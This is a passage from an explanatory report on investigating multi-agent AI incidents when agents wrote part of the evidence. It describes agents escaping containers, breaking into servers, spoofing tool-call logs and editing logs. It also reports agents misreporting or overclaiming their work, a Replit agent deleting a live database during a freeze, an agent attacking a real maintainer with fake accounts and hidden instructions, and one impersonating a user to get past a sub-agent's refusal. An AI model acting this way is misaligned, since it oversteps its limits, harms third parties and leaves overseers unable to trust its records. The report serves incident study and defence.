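# Reconstructing the causes of multi-agent AI incidents when the agents wrote part of the record

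## What evidence does a multi-agent incident leave, and who wrote it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files written by the agents they were investigating.

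Smaller incidents leave the same mixture of records. Ordinary software writes some of them while the agents work, and the agents write the rest. An investigator has to start by sorting the records by who wrote them, because an agent's description of an action can differ from a server's entry for it.

### Basic terms

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. The code around it passes inputs to the model, reads its outputs and connects it to the tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this code scaffolding. A tool call is one action that an agent requests from software outside the model. The model writes the request with its inputs, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then produces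 its next piece of text.

A transcript is the stored sequence of one agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, is what a model writes while working towards an action or an answer. A self-report is an agent's own statement of what it did, usually its final message to a user or another agent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes a test run's transcript from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end by writing that it booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

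In a multi-agent system, several agents affect one another's work through messages, shared files or shared services. Developers often build these systems deliberately, with one agent assigning tasks to others, though the systems can also arise unplanned. OpenAI meant to isolate the July agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. An incident is an event in which the use of AI agents caused harm, directly or indirectly, or nearly did.

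### The records and their authors

An agent-authored record is any evidence whose wording an agent chose. An independent record, such as a server's access log, is evidence written by a component that the agent does not control. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) apply this division to single coding agents in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. In each session, the agent writes a plan and a self-report, and the scaffolding logs the executed tool calls as they happen. Several agents sharing servers leave more kinds of evidence.

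| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | How an agent could shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server and network logs | The server, or monitoring software | That a request arrived, when, and under which account | Using another account, going through a relay, or gaining the access needed to edit the log |
| Tool-call log | The scaffolding | The inputs an agent submitted and the result that came back | Tampering with the software that executes the calls, or causing entries to be lost |
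| Files and databases left behind | The agent chooses the contents; the storage system records that they exist | The end state, such as whether a reservation or a file exists | Deleting or overwriting them, or giving them harmless-looking names |
| Messages between agents | The sending agent | What other agents could have read | Wording, omission, or posting under another name |
| Memory notes for later agents | An earlier agent, or an earlier run of the same one | What the later agent had to start from | Leaving out failures, or recording guesses as findings |
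| Stated plans | The agent, before acting | Which steps the agent proposed | Staying vague, or leaving an old plan in place |
| Reasoning text | The model; some systems store only a summary | Considerations the model wrote down before acting | Leaving a consideration unwritten, or writing for an expected reader |
| Final reports | The agent, after acting | What the user or the next agent learned about the work | Leaving actions out, or claiming checks that never took place |

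Server and network logs are the best starting point, since no agent composes them. In its 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an alert that a monitoring tool raised on 27 June about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. The alert was based only on traffic, not on anything an agent had written about itself.

Such logs often identify an account or an address but not which agent was using it. OpenAI had given many of its test environments the same credential for Artifactory, the internal service that supplied agents with software packages, so an entry under that credential could not by itself identify one agent. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents also sent commands to captured machines through a public dataset that both the agents and the machines read and wrote, so a log of direct connections between them would not have shown these commands.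 An agent can also influence an entry without altering the log. METR describes one that chose, from a set of stolen access tokens, the one whose account looked more established.

Files have mixed authorship. One of the July agents submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under the label "isolated diagnostics". The repository held both the label and the code, but an investigator who read only the label would have learned nothing about what the code was for. Messages also have mixed authorship. The July agents wrote theirs into directory names on the Artifactory server, so the agents chose the words and the server recorded that entries with those names existed. These records are solid evidence that the messages existed, but an investigator needs another source to establish whether their contents were true.

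Even the sender's name is part of what the agent writes. The July message board did not check names, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name, which triggered a response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which ties a message to whoever holds a particular key but doesn't show whether the message is accurate. METR could identify most authors by finding the tool call that had posted each message in the transcripts. That check relied on a record the scaffolding had kept, and it showed that each name usually belonged to one consistent agent.

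Plans are hard to use as evidence because an agent often leaves more than one. Some coding agents keep a structured task list and also announce their next steps in prose. In 535 sessions that contained both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured an average overlap of only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to an agent typically writing the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after it has read the code. An investigator who finds that an agent departed from one plan should check whether it was following the other.

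Reasoning text varies even more, both in length and in whether it is raw or summarized. METR had the raw text for about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which they take as a sign that the tools had stored summaries. Final reports survive far more often and are what most users read. Several research groups have measured how far these reports differ from the logs.

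### What happened, why, and what caused the harm

Investigators have to establish what happened, why an agent did it, and what caused the harm. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Independent records can often establish what actions were taken and what effects they had. In an automated money transfer, an example from *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), the investigator may need to know what the agent submitted, where the destination account had appeared beforehand, and which document the agent cited for it. The tool log can establish which account was submitted and what result came back, but the agent's accompanying explanation establishes only what the agent said. According to the paper, if the saved records do not link a citation to a particular document, an investigator who guesses the right document has still not found it in the evidence.

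It is harder to establish why an agent acted than what it did, because different reasons can produce the same action. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker make the assistant reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. A log of the incoming email and the outgoing data would fit either explanation. The model's written reasoning might help show which is correct, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

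The harm usually has causes beyond the agent. Ezell and colleagues sort the contributing factors into those of the system (training, system prompt, scaffolding), those of the context (the task, the tools, the information the agent met) and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. In EchoLeak, the scaffolding let the malicious email through, the attacker could place that email in an inbox that Copilot read, and the model complied. They treat reasoning text, the model's actions and log metadata such as timestamps as evidence for all three kinds of factor, user prompts and web pages as evidence only for the context, and change logs and system documentation as evidence only for the system. So investigators with a complete and accurate set of transcripts could still be unable to explain why nobody had built a better filter.

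### How far a tool-call log can be trusted

*NovaFabric* (2026), a design for preserving evidence of agent runs, distinguishes what an agent reports from what the agent and its tools demonstrably did at the system's boundary. A tool-call log is evidence of the second kind and deserves more weight than a final report that conflicts with it. But a log entry contains only a request and a result, so investigators have to infer that the requested command ran, which is normally a safe inference.

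The July agents broke out of their containers, the closed-off environments in which they were supposed to work, and replaced part of the software that executed tool calls. An agent could then appear to issue one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, the agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The damage to this investigation is limited because all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps needed to set up the spoof. This is less reassuring for other investigations, because METR's automated search missed some instances that turned up in other ways, and a careful forgery would be harder to spot than these tests.

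Gaps in the record are a more ordinary problem. Most of the July transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers sometimes reset to an earlier state and wiped the recent record. A reset also returned the agent's memory to that earlier state, but its message board posts remained. One agent's reasoning text shows it finding messages that it did not remember sending. The agent-authored record was the only one left for the wiped period. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions.

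Where a log is stored also matters. Many of the July agents edited or deleted logs inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate mechanism stored those out of the agents' reach. The message board was more exposed. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the entries much, but could not rule it out. A record that is independent when the software writes it can therefore stop being independent later in the same incident, if an agent gains the power to change it.

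Common tools do little to guard against this. *NovaFabric* surveyed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing products in June 2026 and found none that used cryptography to make later edits to stored traces detectable. That protection would not have exposed the spoofed tool calls anyway, because their results were already false when logged. To catch those, an investigator needs a record from another component, such as the server the command was supposed to reach. Such records may also expire. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing under its agreements with some customers.

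### When a false statement is also a cause

When several agents work together, one agent's false statement can change the event, because another agent may take it as input and act on it, whereas a false statement in a lone agent's final report misleads people after the event.

An agent noticed the interval between two waves of container resets, predicted that another wave would follow at the same interval, and warned the others on the July message board. Some of them brought their plans forward, but no resets came at the predicted time. An investigator needs the warning to explain why those agents hurried, even though it is worthless as a description of the resets.

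Memory notes work the same way over a longer span. One agent passed its working notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. According to the notes, someone had already inspected a certain piece of source code, and the new agent decided in its reasoning text that it did not need to look. If such a note is wrong, the later agent's log will be missing a check, and only the note explains why.

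The same handover included a mistake with larger consequences. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. They had worked out how to compute the string without breaking in, but the notes included a warning that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check. Much of what the agents did next, including the work on spoofing tool calls and the search of Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, was based on that error. It is less clear how much the messages were responsible. The idea of such a check came from a published paper about the test, which agents could also read, so some of them might have made the same mistake without any message.

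An investigator has to check the claims in each message against independent records, since believing an unreliable message would bring its errors into the reconstruction. Unreliable messages still belong in the reconstruction because they can influence what other agents do. The investigator therefore also has to establish when each message was sent, who sent it, which agents read it and what they did differently afterwards.

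*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording multi-agent systems for later investigation, builds in a version of this split. It leaves self-reports out of its causal model, captures traffic between agents regardless of content, and uses a component outside the agent to label the source of each piece of text. The record is meant to be complete only for particular channels. This restriction matters because the July agents communicated through directory names on a package server, and some also used property fields on the same server, an outside file-sharing service and Hugging Face datasets. Nobody had set up any of these as a channel between agents.

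## How closely do agents' reports match what they did?

In 2026, several research groups compared agents' final reports with the tool-call logs. They found that reports leave out most of what agents do, which is partly unavoidable, and that many contain claims the logs don't support.

### How much of the log a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with logs in 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who had opted into logging. The researchers sorted every logged action into one of six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and everything else. A language model split each final report into separate claims. Software then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using file names and commands where possible and a language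 model otherwise.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches. For a log L and a report R:

$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{\text{actions in } L \text{ that a claim in } R \text{ matches}}{\text{all actions in } L}$$

Suppose an agent reads seven files, makes three edits and then stops. It reports that it fixed a function and ran the tests. The first claim matches one of the edits, but the agent never ran the tests. The report therefore covers one of the agent's ten actions, so omission is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

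Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the mean omission score, the share of actions a report leaves out, was 0.906. On average, then, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. But the median session had 59 actions and the median report made only four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a four-claim report on a 59-action session cannot score below 0.93. The score therefore mostly measures how short reports are. It also gives opening a file the same weight as deleting one, although an investigator cares much more about deletions.

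A second test measured how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored that list against the log with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed actions. The mean score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the agent's activity. Brevity limits this score too, since four correct guesses against a 59-action log would score only 0.13.

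The omission rate in agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an investigator can't pick out those sessions by looking for unusually thin reports.

### Why reports can resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act, so a report can be compared with the plan as well as with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first measured how far each agent departed from its plan. They used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a plan P:

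$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

Here |P| is the number of planned steps. If the agent in the example had planned to read the code, edit it and run the tests, its log would contain the first two steps in order but not the third, so divergence would be 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The median was also 0.33 across the 2,646 sessions in which the researchers could recover a plan.

They then asked whether the report looks more like the plan or more like the log. They call the difference repair, because a report that follows an abandoned plan smooths over the departure from it:

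$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

The example report has two steps, an edit and a test run. The plan contains both (2/2), but the log contains only the edit (1/2). Repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Most reports did not lean this way. Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value. But repair rose by an estimated 0.77 as divergence went from 0 to 1, and controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the estimate. Reports tracked the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to describe something closer to the plan when agents abandoned it.

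Part of that link follows from how the measures are defined. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything a report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair cannot be above zero when divergence is zero. But when divergence was at its highest, reports resembled the plan more than the log, which the definitions do not require. The six action types are also coarse, because a test run and a text search both count as running a command.

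Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not know why the drift happens. Models may have learned to write coherent stories, or may use the plan as an outline when they summarise. Either way, a report that agrees with the plan is weak evidence that the agent carried the plan out, since the agent wrote both.

### Claims of work that did not happen

Some reports also claim work the agent didn't do. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims against the logs by hand, they found that one agent had reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push. The researchers could not reliably estimate how common such claims were overall, because the model they used as a judge agreed too poorly with human readers.

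In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that depends less on judgement. They asked agents to review every file in a collection and describe the review's scope. The five tasks included planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

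The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had returned even one line found nowhere else in the collection. Because this standard is generous, it is hard to dispute that a file was untouched. A language model then compared the delivered report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted incomplete reviews by whether the agents falsely claimed the review was complete, did not mention the gap, or disclosed it.

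Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 review runs across twelve models. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the untouched files. The last three columns of the table give shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed to be complete | Left the gap unmentioned | Disclosed the gap |
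|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
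| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Gemini has fewer runs because it refused three of the tasks. The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that its work was complete but usually didn't mention the gap, while Fable 5 did nearly the opposite. An investigator who searched only for false statements would underestimate the problem with some models.

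An agent's claim to have reviewed everything is also a poor guide to how much it read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew not to rely on those reviews.

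These rates come from only five tasks, all demanding. The researchers built large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined most of the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus. However, the rates may understate overclaiming, because the researchers did not count cases where an agent read one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full.

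### How often this happens in ordinary work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, typically by claiming success too early. The share was higher for agents run from a command line (26.66%) than for agents built into a code editor (20.36%).

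The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how many reports are wrong. It leaves out accurate reports and false reports that no developer noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. But the rise was not statistically significant within either of the two settings, so some of it may come from the growing share of command-line sessions.

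Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used some of those complaints to study how agents' reports go wrong. They selected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims, a few of them in more than one category.

Overstated success was the largest category, at 69.3% of the claims. In one case an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the user's request concerned a different repository. In 13.3% of the claims, the agent misreported an observation. For example, one agent counted 14 pending tasks in a directory that held ten. In 12.4%, the agent gave a faulty technical explanation, often presenting a possible cause as an established one. In the remaining category, at 8.3%, the agent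 applied real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version.

Many of these reports describe real work alongside the false claim, so an investigator who confirms that the tests passed and the push succeeded could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole report is accurate. Yang and colleagues left 56 further claims unclassified because the logs did not establish the state of the work, even though the user and the agent had agreed that something was wrong.

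To estimate how common the problem is, they checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the transcript preceding each one and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). "Unfaithful" claims include those that go further than the evidence as well as those the evidence contradicts, so some could have been true.

They also built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that prompts a language model to look for the four kinds of problem and cite evidence from the transcript. They compared it with the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and the one-line request caught 59.7%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful, compared with 78.8% for the one-line request. FaithDetector's macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims,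 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the one-line request.

A checker like this could save an investigator a lot of reading, but it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Its verdicts also depend on what the transcript contains. In one false alarm, an agent correctly reported that an installation had created a file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked that the file existed. The researchers add that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

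Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Tang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all drew on SWE-chat, and Yang's group started from the labels made by Tang's group. Agreement among these three studies is therefore weaker support than if each had used a separate collection. The experiment by Smyth and colleagues is independent of them.

All four studies also treat the transcript as the record of what happened. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, added a monitor outside the agent's environment that recorded changes to files. A security problem occurred in 62 of their trials, and the agent's final report mentioned it in only 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the harmful code had run, although the independent audits had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The trials used a single scaffold and a sparse test environment, and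 nobody had asked the agents for a security report. The agents that didn't mention the problem may therefore have read the task narrowly, but that doesn't explain the three denials.

### What reports get right

Any useful summary leaves things out. A developer who asked for a bug fix doesn't want a list of forty file reads, and a report that listed every action would be as long as the log. Omitting many actions is a fault only when knowing about one of them would have changed what the reader did next.

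Many reports are accurate about what they do mention. Yang, He and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 62.76% of their sampled reports. Their published scores for the detector imply that annotators judged roughly four out of five individual claims faithful.

Stricter definitions give much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated check for training episodes in which the final report contradicts what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a shared set of tasks, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The check flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it would miss most unreported gaps and overstatements. Its rate also covers all episodes, including those in which the model finished the work and had no shortfall to report, whereas the 80.4% from Smyth and colleagues covers only reviews that were already incomplete.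 The two figures can both be right, but neither gives the chance that a particular report from an incident is false.

Agents' reports mostly err by claiming too much success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents to order, and found that some builders claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. Tang and colleagues likewise found that agents reported partial or unverified work as complete. An agent can also overstate a failure, as happened in a well-known case from 2025.

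### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent such changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted that it had run commands without permission.

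Lemkin then asked about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the agent called a rollback "impossible in this case" and said it had destroyed all versions of the database. He later wrote that the rollback did work. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

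The agent was right about the deletion but wrong that it was permanent, as trying the rollback showed. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that covers "any database changes", which should have raised doubt about the agent's claim. But the same description refers to the user's development environment, and the agent had deleted a live database, so the wording alone could not settle the question.

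The false statement spread before anyone corrected it. Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation could not be reversed and treated the agent's account of the damage as evidence, writing that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion".

According to Fortune, the agent may have fabricated its answer, or it may not have known what recovery options existed. The published material doesn't show which happened. A log might show whether the agent had tried a rollback or read the documentation before it answered, but no such log is public. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

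### Omission, overclaim and deception

Accounts of such cases often use the word "lie" for three different things. An omission is an action that appears in the log but not in the report. An overclaim is a statement that the agent did or checked something when the log shows it did not. The third is a failure to mention unfinished work, which Smyth and colleagues count separately because it fits neither definition but can mislead just as badly.

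A statement is deliberately deceptive only if the agent had information showing that it was false or misleading, and made it in order to give the reader a false belief. A log can often establish the first condition. For example, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has a record of its own tool calls that contradicts the claim. Comparing the report with the log does not establish the second condition, because it does not show why the agent made the statement.

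Agents can overclaim without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful because graders can't always verify that the work was done. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never taught them the difference between doing work and reporting it. The researchers tested neither explanation. They note that OpenAI blamed graders that couldn't verify the work for false claims by its o3 model, and later rewarded honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

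Some evidence does point towards deception. For an earlier system card, on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic set up tasks in which models could come across leaked answers. All the Claude models it tested were less likely to mention using the answers when their instructions described using them as cheating, a difference that ordinary forgetfulness would not explain. Yet when asked directly, the models admitted to seeing the leak in the vast majority of cases, which one would not expect from a determined deceiver.

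A clearer example comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1. A sub-agent had refused to post a code review because another agent's message did not count as the user's consent. In its reasoning text, Fable 5.1 noted that an instruction in the opening prompt of a new session "may be treated as the user's instruction". It then started a new sub-agent with a message written in the user's name, which falsely stated that the user had written the review. An automated safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found circumvention of restrictions, including this case, in less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

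The July agents' experiments with faking tool results also involved false records meant for a scorer. Together, this evidence establishes that agents routinely leave things out of their reports and often overclaim when a task is long or tedious. Agents have deliberately deceived in particular cases, but none of these studies measures how often. An investigator who has only a report and a log that conflict can call the report an overclaim, but not a deliberate deception. That would take evidence about motive, such as reasoning text, which has its own problems.

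### What this means for teams of agents

Nearly all of these measurements come from single coding agents reporting to a human. When sub-agents took part, researchers seldom measured the sub-agents' reports separately. Tang and colleagues, for example, counted sub-agents' output as part of the parent agent's turns. No comparable study has measured the accuracy of the messages that agents in a large team send one another, which could be higher or lower than that of reports to users.

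The nearest direct evidence is a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues, with 1,200 runs on six Claude and GPT models. They either required agents to delegate parts of the file reviews to sub-agents or prohibited them from doing so. Delegation increased the share of runs where the agents together touched every file. But among reviews that were still incomplete, misleading reports became more common in the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% in the GPT models. A coordinating agent that receives several confident summaries may have no sign that anything is missing.

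Agents in a team often report to other agents, which tend not to question what they are told. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries? (2026)* describes agents that accepted one another's claims without checking them. In one pattern, a single agent falsely reported that it had "no access" to something, and the other agents believed it and stopped trying. The error resembles the one in the Replit case, except that no user was there to try the step the agent had said was impossible. Information can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent (2026)*, weaker sub-agents passed on a warning sign in their summaries in only 96 of 180 cases.

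The more reports a team of agents writes, the more likely it is that at least one contains an unfaithful claim. If each report had the 37.24% chance of containing one that Yang, He and colleagues found in their sample, and errors were independent, five reports would include at least one such claim about 90% of the time. Independence is unlikely, since agents copy from one another and often run on the same model, so the true figure could be quite different. An investigator should still expect some false or unsupported claims in the reports from any sizeable team.

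Checking whether agents' reports match what they did requires a log for every agent, including short-lived sub-agents. The coordinating agent's transcript may contain only a sub-agent's summary, and comparing that summary with the final report would show only whether the coordinator copied it faithfully. Smyth and colleagues found that the coding tools they tested stored sub-agents' activity in different ways, so they had to collect those records separately before they could measure what the agents had read.

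## Can an agent tell investigators why it acted?

An investigator can look for an agent's motive in the reasoning text the agent wrote before it acted and in the answers it gives when questioned afterwards. The agent chose the words in both, but the reasoning text is more useful because, unlike the later answers, it could have influenced the action. The model answering the questions may also know no more about what happened than the investigator does.

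An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare the two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agent had real internet access, and in one run it attacked the maintainer of a public software project who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

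The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the organisers had invented them for the exercise. This suggested that it attacked them because it took them for simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues set out to test this explanation.

### Questioning an agent afterwards

A language model keeps no memory of a run apart from the text in its context window and any notes the scaffolding saved. Long runs overflow the window, so the scaffolding periodically has the model replace its history with a summary, a step called compaction. An agent questioned after that can work only from the summary. In the AISI run, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so an agent consulting it would have read its own mistake as background information.

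If the run has already ended, investigators have to start a new instance of the model and give it the transcript. That instance took none of the actions and reads the transcript much as an outside analyst would. Unlike an analyst, it repeats much of the original computation when it reads the identical text, so it might have access to some trace of what drove the action, but its answer won't necessarily draw on that trace.

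Questioning an agent can also prompt it to form thoughts it didn't have while acting. In a follow-up experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. During the task, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning text that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it said 45% of the time that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose. Unwritten suspicion may explain some of the difference. But the question also gave the model a reason to work out a purpose, and an investigator might mistake a suspicion it formed only when questioned for one it had during the task.

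Even with a complete transcript and a neutral question, the model answers by generating a plausible explanation, which may not describe what it computed. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, internally added 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel process worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum must end in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked it how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

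One possible reason, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written but had to learn for itself how to add. A reader of the exchange would have seen no sign of the mismatch, since the answer was right and the method the model described works. The experiment shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached that answer. But it covered a simple task on an older model, so it can't show how often explanations of complex actions are wrong.

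People also sometimes explain their behaviour without knowing what influenced it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which this happened and argued that such explanations come from general beliefs about what would plausibly cause the behaviour. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

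An experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), reported in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, comes closer to the position of a new model instance. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face in front of them. Many didn't notice, and the reasons they gave for choices they had not made differed very little from their reasons for real ones. A new instance that explains a transcript is likewise accounting for a choice it did not make. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson replied that people can sometimes report the causes of their behaviour correctly, and that researchers should study when they can. The same may hold for models, but an investigator can't tell from an answer alone whether it is correct.

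The AISI experiments showed that an agent's answers can predict its conduct poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Starting from each edited summary, they either resumed the task, with a simulator supplying the tool results, or asked the model direct questions.

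After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued attacking when the task resumed. Even with all 16 clarifications, it did so in every run. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

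An investigator who had only interviewed Mythos 5 could have concluded that it understood the situation and would have stopped. Interviews are safer as a source of leads. An agent may mention a file, account or message that the investigator can look up in an independent record. The investigator can rely on that record whatever the agent's reason for mentioning the item.

### Whether reasoning text mentions what influenced the agent

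Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. They cannot observe that process directly in most models, so they often plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it.

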